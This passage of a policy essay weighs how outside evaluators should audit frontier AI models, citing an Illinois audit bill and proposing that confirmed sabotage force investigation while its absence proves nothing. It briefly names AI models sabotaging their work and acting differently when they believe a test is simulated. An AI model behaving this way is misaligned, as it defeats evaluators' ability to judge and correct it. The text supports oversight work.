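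Access also has drawbacks. Evaluators could leak trade secrets, companies have to provide staff to help them, and few people are qualified to do the work. Verdicts will also vary, because teams that are free to follow their own leads will find different things. A law can require access without setting any consequence for a bad report. Illinois partly takes this approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for its framework and related duties, which is easier to repeat than a judgement about the model's character.

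For dangerous capabilities, a fixed threshold could work if assessors can update the tasks and record the conditions. For misalignment, a one-sided rule seems more realistic. If evaluators confirmed that a model had sabotaged its work, the company would have to investigate and justify any release. If they found no sabotage, the model would not be presumed safe. Järviniemi and colleagues support the first half of this rule when they recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. But the rule would give companies a reason not to look hard for sabotage, so it would work only if outsiders also had the right to look for it.
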